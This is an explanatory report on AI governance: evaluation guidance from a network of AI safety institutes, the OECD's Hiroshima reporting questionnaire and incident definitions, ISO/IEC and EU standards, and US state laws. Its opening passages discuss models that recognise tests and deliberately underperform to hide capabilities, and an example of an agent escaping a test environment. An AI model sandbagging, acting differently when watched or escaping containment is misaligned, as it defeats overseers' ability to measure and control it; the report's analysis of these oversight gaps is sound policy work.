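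Safety during the test is another gap. Unlike a model answering exam questions, an agent with real tools can do damage, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. Evaluators need to isolate the agent, but an obviously artificial environment can reveal that it is being tested. Some agents in the 2025 exercise did notice. The Singaporean paper recommends both realism and isolation but doesn't resolve how to get enough of each.

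Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem, and the July document mostly warns about it rather than giving a method for handling it. It advises evaluators to report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. Scanning transcripts will not catch every case, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The Network acknowledges this possibility and notes that researchers do not yet have an established way to measure it.

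How much this matters depends on the test. It can make a test of propensities misleading, but the Network avoided that problem by leaving propensities out. In a test of capability, the concern is that the model may deliberately do badly. Better prompts help with a model that misunderstood or refused the task, but they may not help with one that is hiding what it can do. Comparing the result with the developer's own score would not expose this either if the model recognised both tests.

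The guidance is detailed and mostly sound on measuring how well a model answers a set of questions, but it is much less helpful to a government deciding whether an agent is safe to release. The members may have been right to begin with the easier subject, since ten governments could agree on it fairly quickly and an evaluator who cannot score a simple test will not manage a complicated one. In their planned work on agents, they will have to deal with questions that better record-keeping cannot answer, starting with how realistic a test environment can be before an agent's mistakes in it become dangerous.

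## What the OECD asks companies to report about their practices and incidents

The Network writes for people who test AI systems. The OECD collects companies' own accounts of how they manage risk, as well as reports of events in which AI caused or could have caused harm.

### From the AI Principles to a questionnaire

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024 to account for generative AI. The principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it, but a developer can agree with all of them without changing its practices.

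The G7 wanted something more specific for developers of the most advanced systems. It started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued a code of conduct that October. The code lists 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including by testing before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
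3. Publish what systems can and cannot do, and what people should not use them for.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including against cyberattacks and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks.
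9. Prioritise AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

At first nobody tracked whether companies followed the code. In March 2024 the G7 agreed to develop, with the OECD's help, a way to monitor whether they did. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the finished version, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in February 2025.

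The OECD's reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The sections covered identifying and evaluating risks; managing risks and securing information; publishing information about systems; governance and incident management; labelling AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. Organisations could write as much or as little as they liked.

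### Who may report and what the OECD checks

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD), or has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so developers such as Moonshot AI cannot report. Bogen and colleagues count 13 more countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies cannot report, including Kenya, a member of the Network.

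The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report at least once a year. The OECD then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true. It publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and states that it does not screen or redact them first.

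Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire may appear with their logos under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can privately ask an organisation for supporting evidence, and it can remove one that gave inaccurate answers or acted inconsistently with its answers. It does not routinely look for false answers, so a journalist, a competitor or a former employee would usually have to find them.

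### The first round

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had received 25 by the end of the year. Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 available in late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire completed it.

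The reports varied widely in length. According to a list compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's was 60 pages, OpenAI's was 30, Fayston Preparatory School's in South Korea was 14, and Anthropic's was 10.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covers 20 of the reports. OECD (2025) highlights two testing methods: adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and disclosed them to clients in contracts that the public cannot see.

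These findings come from voluntary self-reports. Firms with weak risk management had little reason to take part, so the industry as a whole may do worse than they suggest. The OECD described developers' methods as "increasingly sophisticated", but it had no earlier round of reports to compare them with.

A long report may contain little about advanced AI. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, submitted 43 pages, more than anyone except Microsoft, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That is useful for a potential client to know, but the report would not help a reader learn how a frontier model's safeguards work.

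The developers of such models were not always more forthcoming. Bogen and colleagues found that some relied heavily on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers and links. A company can later change or delete a linked page, leaving readers unable to tell what the company originally reported.

Companies' answers were often vague, partly because many questions amounted to "Does your organisation do this?", which a company could answer without explaining how. On privacy, for example, companies typically wrote that they had policies but gave little detail on matters such as how they kept personal information out of training data. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described adversarial testing but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether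 their safeguards worked.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD revised it to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized companies, and to make their answers easier to compare.

In the first round, companies were unsure what to report on. Thirteen of the 24 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. Small firms that build on someone else's model often could not answer questions about its training data.

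OECD (2026) lists the main changes in version 2.0, which now distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue when they explain their methods. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each applies it.

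Four months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had recommended guidance for different roles and a mix of structured and open questions. They also wanted readers to know which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what it found. The OECD still does not verify the answers itself.

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and, this time, Mistral. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. Between June and September, 31 organisations reported, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. That is more than in all of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges.

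The OECD has extended the deadline for including reports in its next full analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Its staff have begun publishing early findings.

The most detailed reporting so far concerns AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can use and the other systems it connects to. Singapore's AI safety institute recommends similar whole-system testing of agents.

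Of the 20 organisations with relevant practices, eight said they assess the whole system. The written answers matter because they show how the practices differ, which the total of 20 does not. Some of the other 12 may also assess the whole system without having said so.

One of the eight, a company with fewer than ten employees, wrote that it checks each AI tool for "which connectors and tools it can reach" and for what it could do without a human. A client can learn from this that the company pays attention to an agent's permissions as well as the quality of its answers, and can ask to see a completed check.

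But that sentence leaves out whether the company has ever rejected a tool, who decides, and whether anyone repeats the check after an update. An example of a tool the company had rejected, and why, would have been far more convincing. A much larger company could have written the same sentence without checking anything, and the OECD would have published it.

### What counts as an AI incident

A company's report on its practices describes how it intends to handle problems. To learn from problems that have occurred, governments need to agree on what to count. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed five categories, based on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

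| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | One that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly causes harm |
| Serious AI incident | One that causes death, other serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
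| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope |

Harm includes damage to people's health (including psychological harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definitions are deliberately broad. They cover misuse as well as malfunction, so fraud can be an AI incident even if the system did what its user wanted. A developer can cause an incident before releasing a system, for example by infringing copyright when training it. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

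A near miss is a hazard rather than an incident. For example, an agent's escape from a test environment is an incident if the agent damages another organisation's systems, but a hazard if staff stop it before it does any harm. The distinction matters for safety because near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

The word "plausibly" is harder to apply. Perset and Aranda set no minimum probability, and they count AI-related risks that could lead to incidents as hazards. Someone could count the release of any model capable of cyberattacks as a hazard, while someone else might wait for evidence that an attacker had tried to use it. Each country can also decide what makes an incident serious. That makes the definitions easier for governments to accept, but two countries could classify the same event differently.

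### One incident, field by field

The definitions became the basis for a standard form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others.

Governments can use the form in voluntary or compulsory reporting schemes. It specifies what information to collect, but it does not require anyone to report and, unlike some laws, sets no deadline.

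For example, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and Grok posted the results publicly. Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, it produced around 3 million such images, about 23,000 of them probably of children, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

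Authorities in several countries responded. Indonesia blocked Grok, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026). xAI limited the image tool to paying users and later added more restrictions.

The table applies the OECD's form to this case. The entries are illustrative, and an asterisk marks a required field.

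| Field | Entry for the Grok case |
|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Grok generated sexual images of real people without consent |
| 2. Description* | Users had Grok alter photographs, and it posted the results on X |
| 3. Link between AI and incident* | Direct cause; intentional misuse |
| 4. Submitter* | For example, an affected person or a regulator |
| 5. First known date | 29 December 2025 or earlier |
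| 6. Countries | Many; hard to list fully |
| 7. Supporting material* | News reports, regulators' statements |
| 8. System and version | Grok; version unclear |
| 9. Developer and deployer | xAI; X |
| 10. Severity* | Serious incident |
| 11. Type of harm* | Psychological; reputational; human rights |
| 12. Amount of harm | About 3 million images; number of victims unknown |
| 13. Wrongful use | Yes |
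| 14. People affected | Children; general public |
| 15. Effect on rights | Yes, including privacy and dignity |
| 16. AI principles involved | Privacy; safety; human rights; accountability |
| 17. Industry | Information and communication |
| 18. Business function | Other: a public social media service |
| 19. Critical infrastructure | No |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Widespread, in many countries |
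| 21. Link to training data | Unknown |
| 22. Link to the model | Possible; cause unclear |
| 23. Usage rights | Free, then fee-based for images |
| 24. Several AI systems interacting | No sign of this |
| 25. Task | Content generation |
| 26. Autonomy | High or medium, depending on interpretation |
| 27. Action taken | Mitigation: limits on the image tool |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Best withheld from the public |
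| 29. Other information | Investigations in several countries |

Most of the form is easy to complete from news reports, but some of the most useful fields are not. Only xAI could say reliably whether Grok's training data or design contributed to the failure. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6787* includes a Guardian article about a Grok post that attributed the failure to "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence.

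Autonomy is ambiguous too. A person requested each image, which suggests human control, but nobody had to approve the result before Grok posted it. The form allows for a count of people affected, but 3 million is the number of images, and the same person could appear in many of them.

Surprisingly, the date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. Someone could submit a valid report on this case without identifying Grok or xAI. This makes sense for members of the public who don't know which system harmed them, but it is a serious gap for a regulator trying to find out which systems cause the most incidents. National authorities can make more fields compulsory, and they would be wise to start with these four.

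### What the incident monitor counts

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds cases in the news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then identifies incidents and hazards and sorts them by features such as industry, severity and type of harm. The OECD labels the monitor's summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official views.

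The Grok case shows the limits of this method. The monitor has at least seven entries on the case, dated from 3 January to 3 February 2026. The earliest, the OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026), covers the images and the first reactions. The latest, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026), covers an investigation by the British privacy regulator. New steps by regulators led to more entries about much the same harm.

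A separate project, the AI Incident Database, has people review each case. Its *Incident 1329* treats the whole affair as one incident, with 28 reports attached. The OECD's monitor lists the same affair as at least seven incidents.

The automatic text can also be wrong. The title of the OECD's *EU Criticizes and Restricts Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026) attributes the restriction to the EU, but according to its summary, the EU criticised Grok and the restriction came from Grok's side.

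Severity is another weak point of the monitor. When Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, its severity levels mostly concerned physical harm: hazard, injury and death. These levels don't fit a case where the main harm was to people's dignity and privacy. The standard form handles such a case better because "serious incident" includes serious violations of human rights. Perset and colleagues wanted the monitor to adopt the form's fields and to accept reports from the public, which would bring in cases that journalists miss.

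The monitor is still useful for spotting new kinds of harm quickly and seeing which ones attract attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A share may grow because a harm has become more common, or only because journalists have become more interested in it.

xAI had not completed the Hiroshima questionnaire by late November 2025, a month before the Grok images spread. Nobody could therefore compare its answers on safeguards with what happened. A voluntary scheme is least informative about the companies that stay out of it, and in this case that included the one responsible for a major incident.

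### Whether the company reports are worth having

Critics of the questionnaire worry that it rewards good writing more than good risk management, and the first round gives them plenty of evidence. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify, and that some small firms mixed useful information with promotion. They reached these conclusions even though the Brookings Institution, which published their study, receives donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all submitted reports.

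Version 2.0 only partly solves the problem. Tick-boxes make it harder to hide a missing practice behind vague prose, but a company can still easily tick a box without showing that it follows the practice. The greatest improvement would come from evidence that others can check, such as test results or an auditor's findings.

Supporters argue, with good reason, that common questions make suppliers easier to compare. Without them, a client would have to search through each supplier's documents, which were written for different purposes. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents the questionnaire as a way to make AI governance less fragmented.

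Salesforce can gain the competitive advantage it hopes for only if clients can tell strong practices from weak ones. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, which could make this easier, but met with objections, according to Bogen and colleagues. The objections may be fair, since a crude score could reward length or the number of boxes ticked, but companies with weak practices would also have good reason to object.

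The questionnaire may help companies internally even if no one compares their answers. Participants told researchers that completing it helped them find gaps, clarify who was responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. This is plausible, especially for a small firm that had never written its policies down, but participants' own accounts do not show that their products became safer.

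The OECD guest post *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison of the questionnaire with EU rules by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 relate to requirements in the AI Act or its code of practice, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partly, so the claim that the questionnaire prepares companies for law is weaker than it first appears.

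According to the post, companies can also reuse evidence they have prepared for the EU when they complete the questionnaire. This saves work for companies that already comply with the law, but not for those that still have to prepare for it. Firms new to regulation could use the questions as a checklist, but a completed report is not proof of compliance, since the OECD says that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

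On balance, the reports are worth having because they make it easy to see which practices a company is willing to claim in public. A client, journalist or regulator can then ask for proof, but the reports are a poor basis for deciding that a company is safe.

### National institutes and the reports

National institutes would be well placed to check some of these claims, but there is little evidence that they use the reports. Bogen and colleagues, whose survey included policymakers, do not name any institute that does, and they suggest that developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers use their answers.

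In the known links between the institutes and the OECD's reporting work, the institutes helped to promote or design the OECD's tools rather than relying on the information companies provide. Japan's institute took part in an event with the OECD on the Hiroshima framework in 2025. An official from the American institute and another from NIST were among the four co-chairs of the expert group that oversaw the incident form.

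An institute with an agreement to test a company's models may not need the reports much. It can learn more from testing the models and talking to the company's engineers than from a general description written for the public. The reports could be more useful for learning about the many companies that no institute tests, or for choosing what to examine. If a developer reported that it limits which tools its agents can use, for example, AISI could try to get around those limits during its next test.

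That would provide some of the verification the OECD does not attempt. A G7 plan to bring the OECD and the Network together could make such cooperation easier. But the companies would have to agree to it, and an institute that found an error in a company's public answer might tell only that company.

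## Technical standards and how guidance enters law

Unlike the OECD's questionnaire, a technical standard gives an outside auditor something to check a company against. But most existing AI standards deal with how a company organises its work and contain little on how to test a frontier model or how much risk is too much.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards organisations, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, and each has one vote. The experts who write the drafts come from companies, universities and public bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time.

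A standard goes through six stages:

1. Proposal: a member suggests a new standard. The others vote on it, and at least five must offer experts to work on it.
2. Working draft: a group of these experts writes the text.
3. Committee draft: the national organisations comment, and the experts revise the text, sometimes more than once.
4. Enquiry: ISO and IEC members have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the subcommittee's active members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
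5. Final vote: members vote yes or no within eight weeks, and the same thresholds apply. ISO and IEC can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. Publication.

Members aim for consensus throughout. A text has consensus when no important group still firmly opposes it after the committee has tried to resolve the objections, so it does not need unanimous support.

An accepted proposal usually takes about three years to become a standard, so one accepted today would probably be published in late 2029. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The drafts include a series on testing AI and a list of data elements for reporting incidents. Unless that list matches the OECD's incident form, companies may end up describing the same incident in two formats.

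### Four standards and what a certificate shows

| Standard | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work | Requirements; a company can obtain a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | How to manage risks from AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | How to assess an AI system's effects on people and society | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | How certification bodies should audit companies against 42001 | Requirements for the auditors |

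ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from. The company can leave out a control if it explains why.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management standard to AI, with advice on identifying, analysing and treating risks. ISO/IEC 42005 advises on when to assess a system's effects, whom to consider and what to record. Both are guidance documents, so neither sets requirements against which an auditor could certify an organisation.

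A 42001 certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Unlike a published OECD report, it shows that an independent auditor examined the company's records, interviewed staff and found that the company has a working system for managing AI.

But the certificate covers the management system, not the models. If a certified developer's new model could break into company networks on its own, the auditor would check that the developer had assessed the risk, compared it with the company's own criteria and recorded a decision. The auditor would not repeat the developer's hacking test or judge whether the criteria were strict enough, so the company could keep its certificate after a reckless decision if it had documented that decision carefully.

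A certificate's scope and date are also worth checking. A company can certify one product or department and leave out the rest. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, about six months before ISO and IEC published 42006, so its auditors could not yet follow the finished rules for this kind of audit.

### The European route from request to presumption

The EU gives some standards a legal effect that ISO and IEC cannot give them. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this method to European product safety rules, which differ from the EU's other digital laws in this respect.

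The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in the request for AI standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A joint committee, JTC 21, then writes the drafts, and national standards organisations appoint its experts. Anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry, after which the national organisations vote on the result.

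The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers. The presumption of conformity applies only after this citation.

If a maker of hiring software follows a cited standard on quality management, for example, an authority that considers its quality management inadequate has to prove it. Using the standards remains voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* points out, but some makers of biometric systems have a further incentive to use them, because applying the relevant harmonised standards in full lets them carry out the conformity assessment themselves instead of paying an outside body to do it.

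The European Commission decided against accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management, although doing so could have saved time. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited "foundational differences" in the two systems' purpose and concept of risk. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company could neglect while meeting all its objectives.

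Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the new European standard maps the EU AI Act's duties to an existing management system.

### The first European standard and the missed deadlines

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC approved for the AI Act. It covers how the provider of a high-risk system organises governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

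Sources give different dates for it because approval, publication and legal effect came separately:

- May 2023: the Commission makes its first request for AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025.
- June 2025: after CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline, the Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025. They miss that one too.
- Late 2025: the public enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 begins. National members have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Adam Leon Smith describes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
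- June 2026: the final vote closes on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
- July 2026: CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
- 14 October 2026: the Commission's decision citing it takes effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

The first request therefore took 41 months to produce one cited standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists the rest as still under development. These include risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and data quality standards, which cover much of what makes a high-risk system safe.

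In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. They asked a small group of JTC 21's experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed the committee to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target.

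The risk management standard, prEN 18228, will almost certainly miss the deadline. Finland collected comments on the draft from May to July 2026 (Finnish standards body SFS, 2026), and the German enquiry ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Rules for uses such as hiring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

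A company could reasonably complain about having to meet requirements before the technical detail existed. But the postponement also means that a slow committee can delay the duties of the companies that take part in it. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by having substitute rules ready. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

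None of these standards specifically covers frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so their developers rely on the code of practice.

### How sound testing became a legal duty

The demand for valid, reproducible model evaluations shows how a principle becomes an obligation. In October 2023, the G7's non-binding code of conduct called on developers to test their systems before release, but it did not define a good test. In November 2024, the members of the Network agreed, in a text that was also non-binding, that risk assessments should be reproducible.

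By then the EU had adopted the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But no recognised standard contained such protocols, so a developer could claim that almost any test met the requirement.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, filled part of the gap. Independent experts wrote it in about nine months with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the AI Office organised the work. Its chapter on safety and security asks for three qualities in an evaluation, which the example of a hacking test makes easier to understand:

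- Internal validity: the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test. A misnamed file that makes a task impossible would fail this requirement.
- External validity: the result says something about behaviour outside the test. If real attackers would give the model better tools and more time, a quick test with a basic set-up may understate the danger.
- Reproducibility: someone using the same data, code and settings would get consistent results.

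Developers that sign the code report their evaluations to the AI Office in a document about each model, normally by the time they release it. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Enforcement began in August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and since then a developer with a badly designed evaluation has risked a fine.

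The Act's duty to evaluate also applies to developers that have not signed the code. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

The code's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

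The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's researchers note that it does not give a presumption of conformity. The AI Office can still find a signatory's evaluations inadequate without having to rebut a presumption in the company's favour.

The code also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for serious risks. It separates the roles of overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. It then turns these roles into a checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

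The Network's July 2026 guidance does something similar for evaluations, because its methods, such as keeping full logs, would help a developer achieve the code's three qualities. A developer accused of poor testing could cite the guidance in its defence, and the AI Office could cite it when asking why the developer had not kept logs. The guidance may therefore gain some practical authority, although the Act does not mention it.

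The Network's 2024 statement may have influenced the code's wording on reproducibility, since the AI Office coordinated that statement with the UK and then organised the drafting of the code. But reproducibility is a basic idea in science, so the experts who wrote the code could have included it without the Network's suggestion.

### American routes: a voluntary framework and state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework organises risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its context), measure (test and track risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Companies can choose which parts to use, and nobody issues certificates of compliance.

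NIST also publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework to other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. A company that has assessed a system's effects for 42001 can look up which parts of NIST's framework the same work supports. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but a match shows only that two texts cover the same subject, and one may still require much more than the other.

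State law can give the framework legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The defence resembles the European presumption, but it protects a company after a violation and does not establish that its product complied.

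The state laws on frontier models rely more on disclosure:

| Route | Legal force | Outside check | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding law, voluntary code | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | No regular audit | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | No regular audit | January 2027 |
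| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | September 2026 |

Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. A framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and good industry practice. A company that writes an ISO standard into its framework can therefore be legally required to follow it, but the company largely decides which standards to use and how.

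Deadlines for reporting incidents differ widely. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York it will have 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Under the EU's code, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. A company with users in all three places will probably plan for the shortest deadline that could apply, since it may not know at first how serious an incident is.

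Illinois goes further than the other two states on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its published framework, which a reader of the framework cannot easily do, but a company that promises little can pass easily.

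The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also relies on auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

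The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls exist. That may be harmless if the auditors spend the month preparing, but an audit means little without agreed criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 could supply some criteria for management and record-keeping, but not for deciding which results in a cyberattack test should stop a release. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also withdraw after a critical audit, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

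### Where national institutes take part

The EU AI Office has the clearest role in standards work of any national institute. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in February 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

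The Office also helps to assess the draft standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Early review can prevent a committee from spending another year on a draft that the Commission would reject. The review also suggests that technical and legal weaknesses in the drafts contributed to the delay, along with the search for consensus.

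In the United States, staff at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, have long taken part in international standards committees. NIST has also begun writing what it calls "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing AI. It plans to offer these to standards bodies so that committees spend less time producing a first version. The drafts also give the United States early influence over the wording, much as CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, shaped the Network's guidance.

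Japan's institute has worked on mappings between NIST's framework and Japanese guidelines for businesses. Singapore has mapped its AI Verify testing framework to NIST's framework.

The Network has no vote in SC 42. For its guidance to become an international standard, a national standards organisation or one of the subcommittee's recognised partners would have to propose it, and the proposal would then go through the usual process. The material on logging, grading and uncertainty would fit well in SC 42's planned series on testing. The institutes have run joint tests and know which instructions fail in practice, so they could contribute more than general principles.

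### Whether the slow process earns its authority

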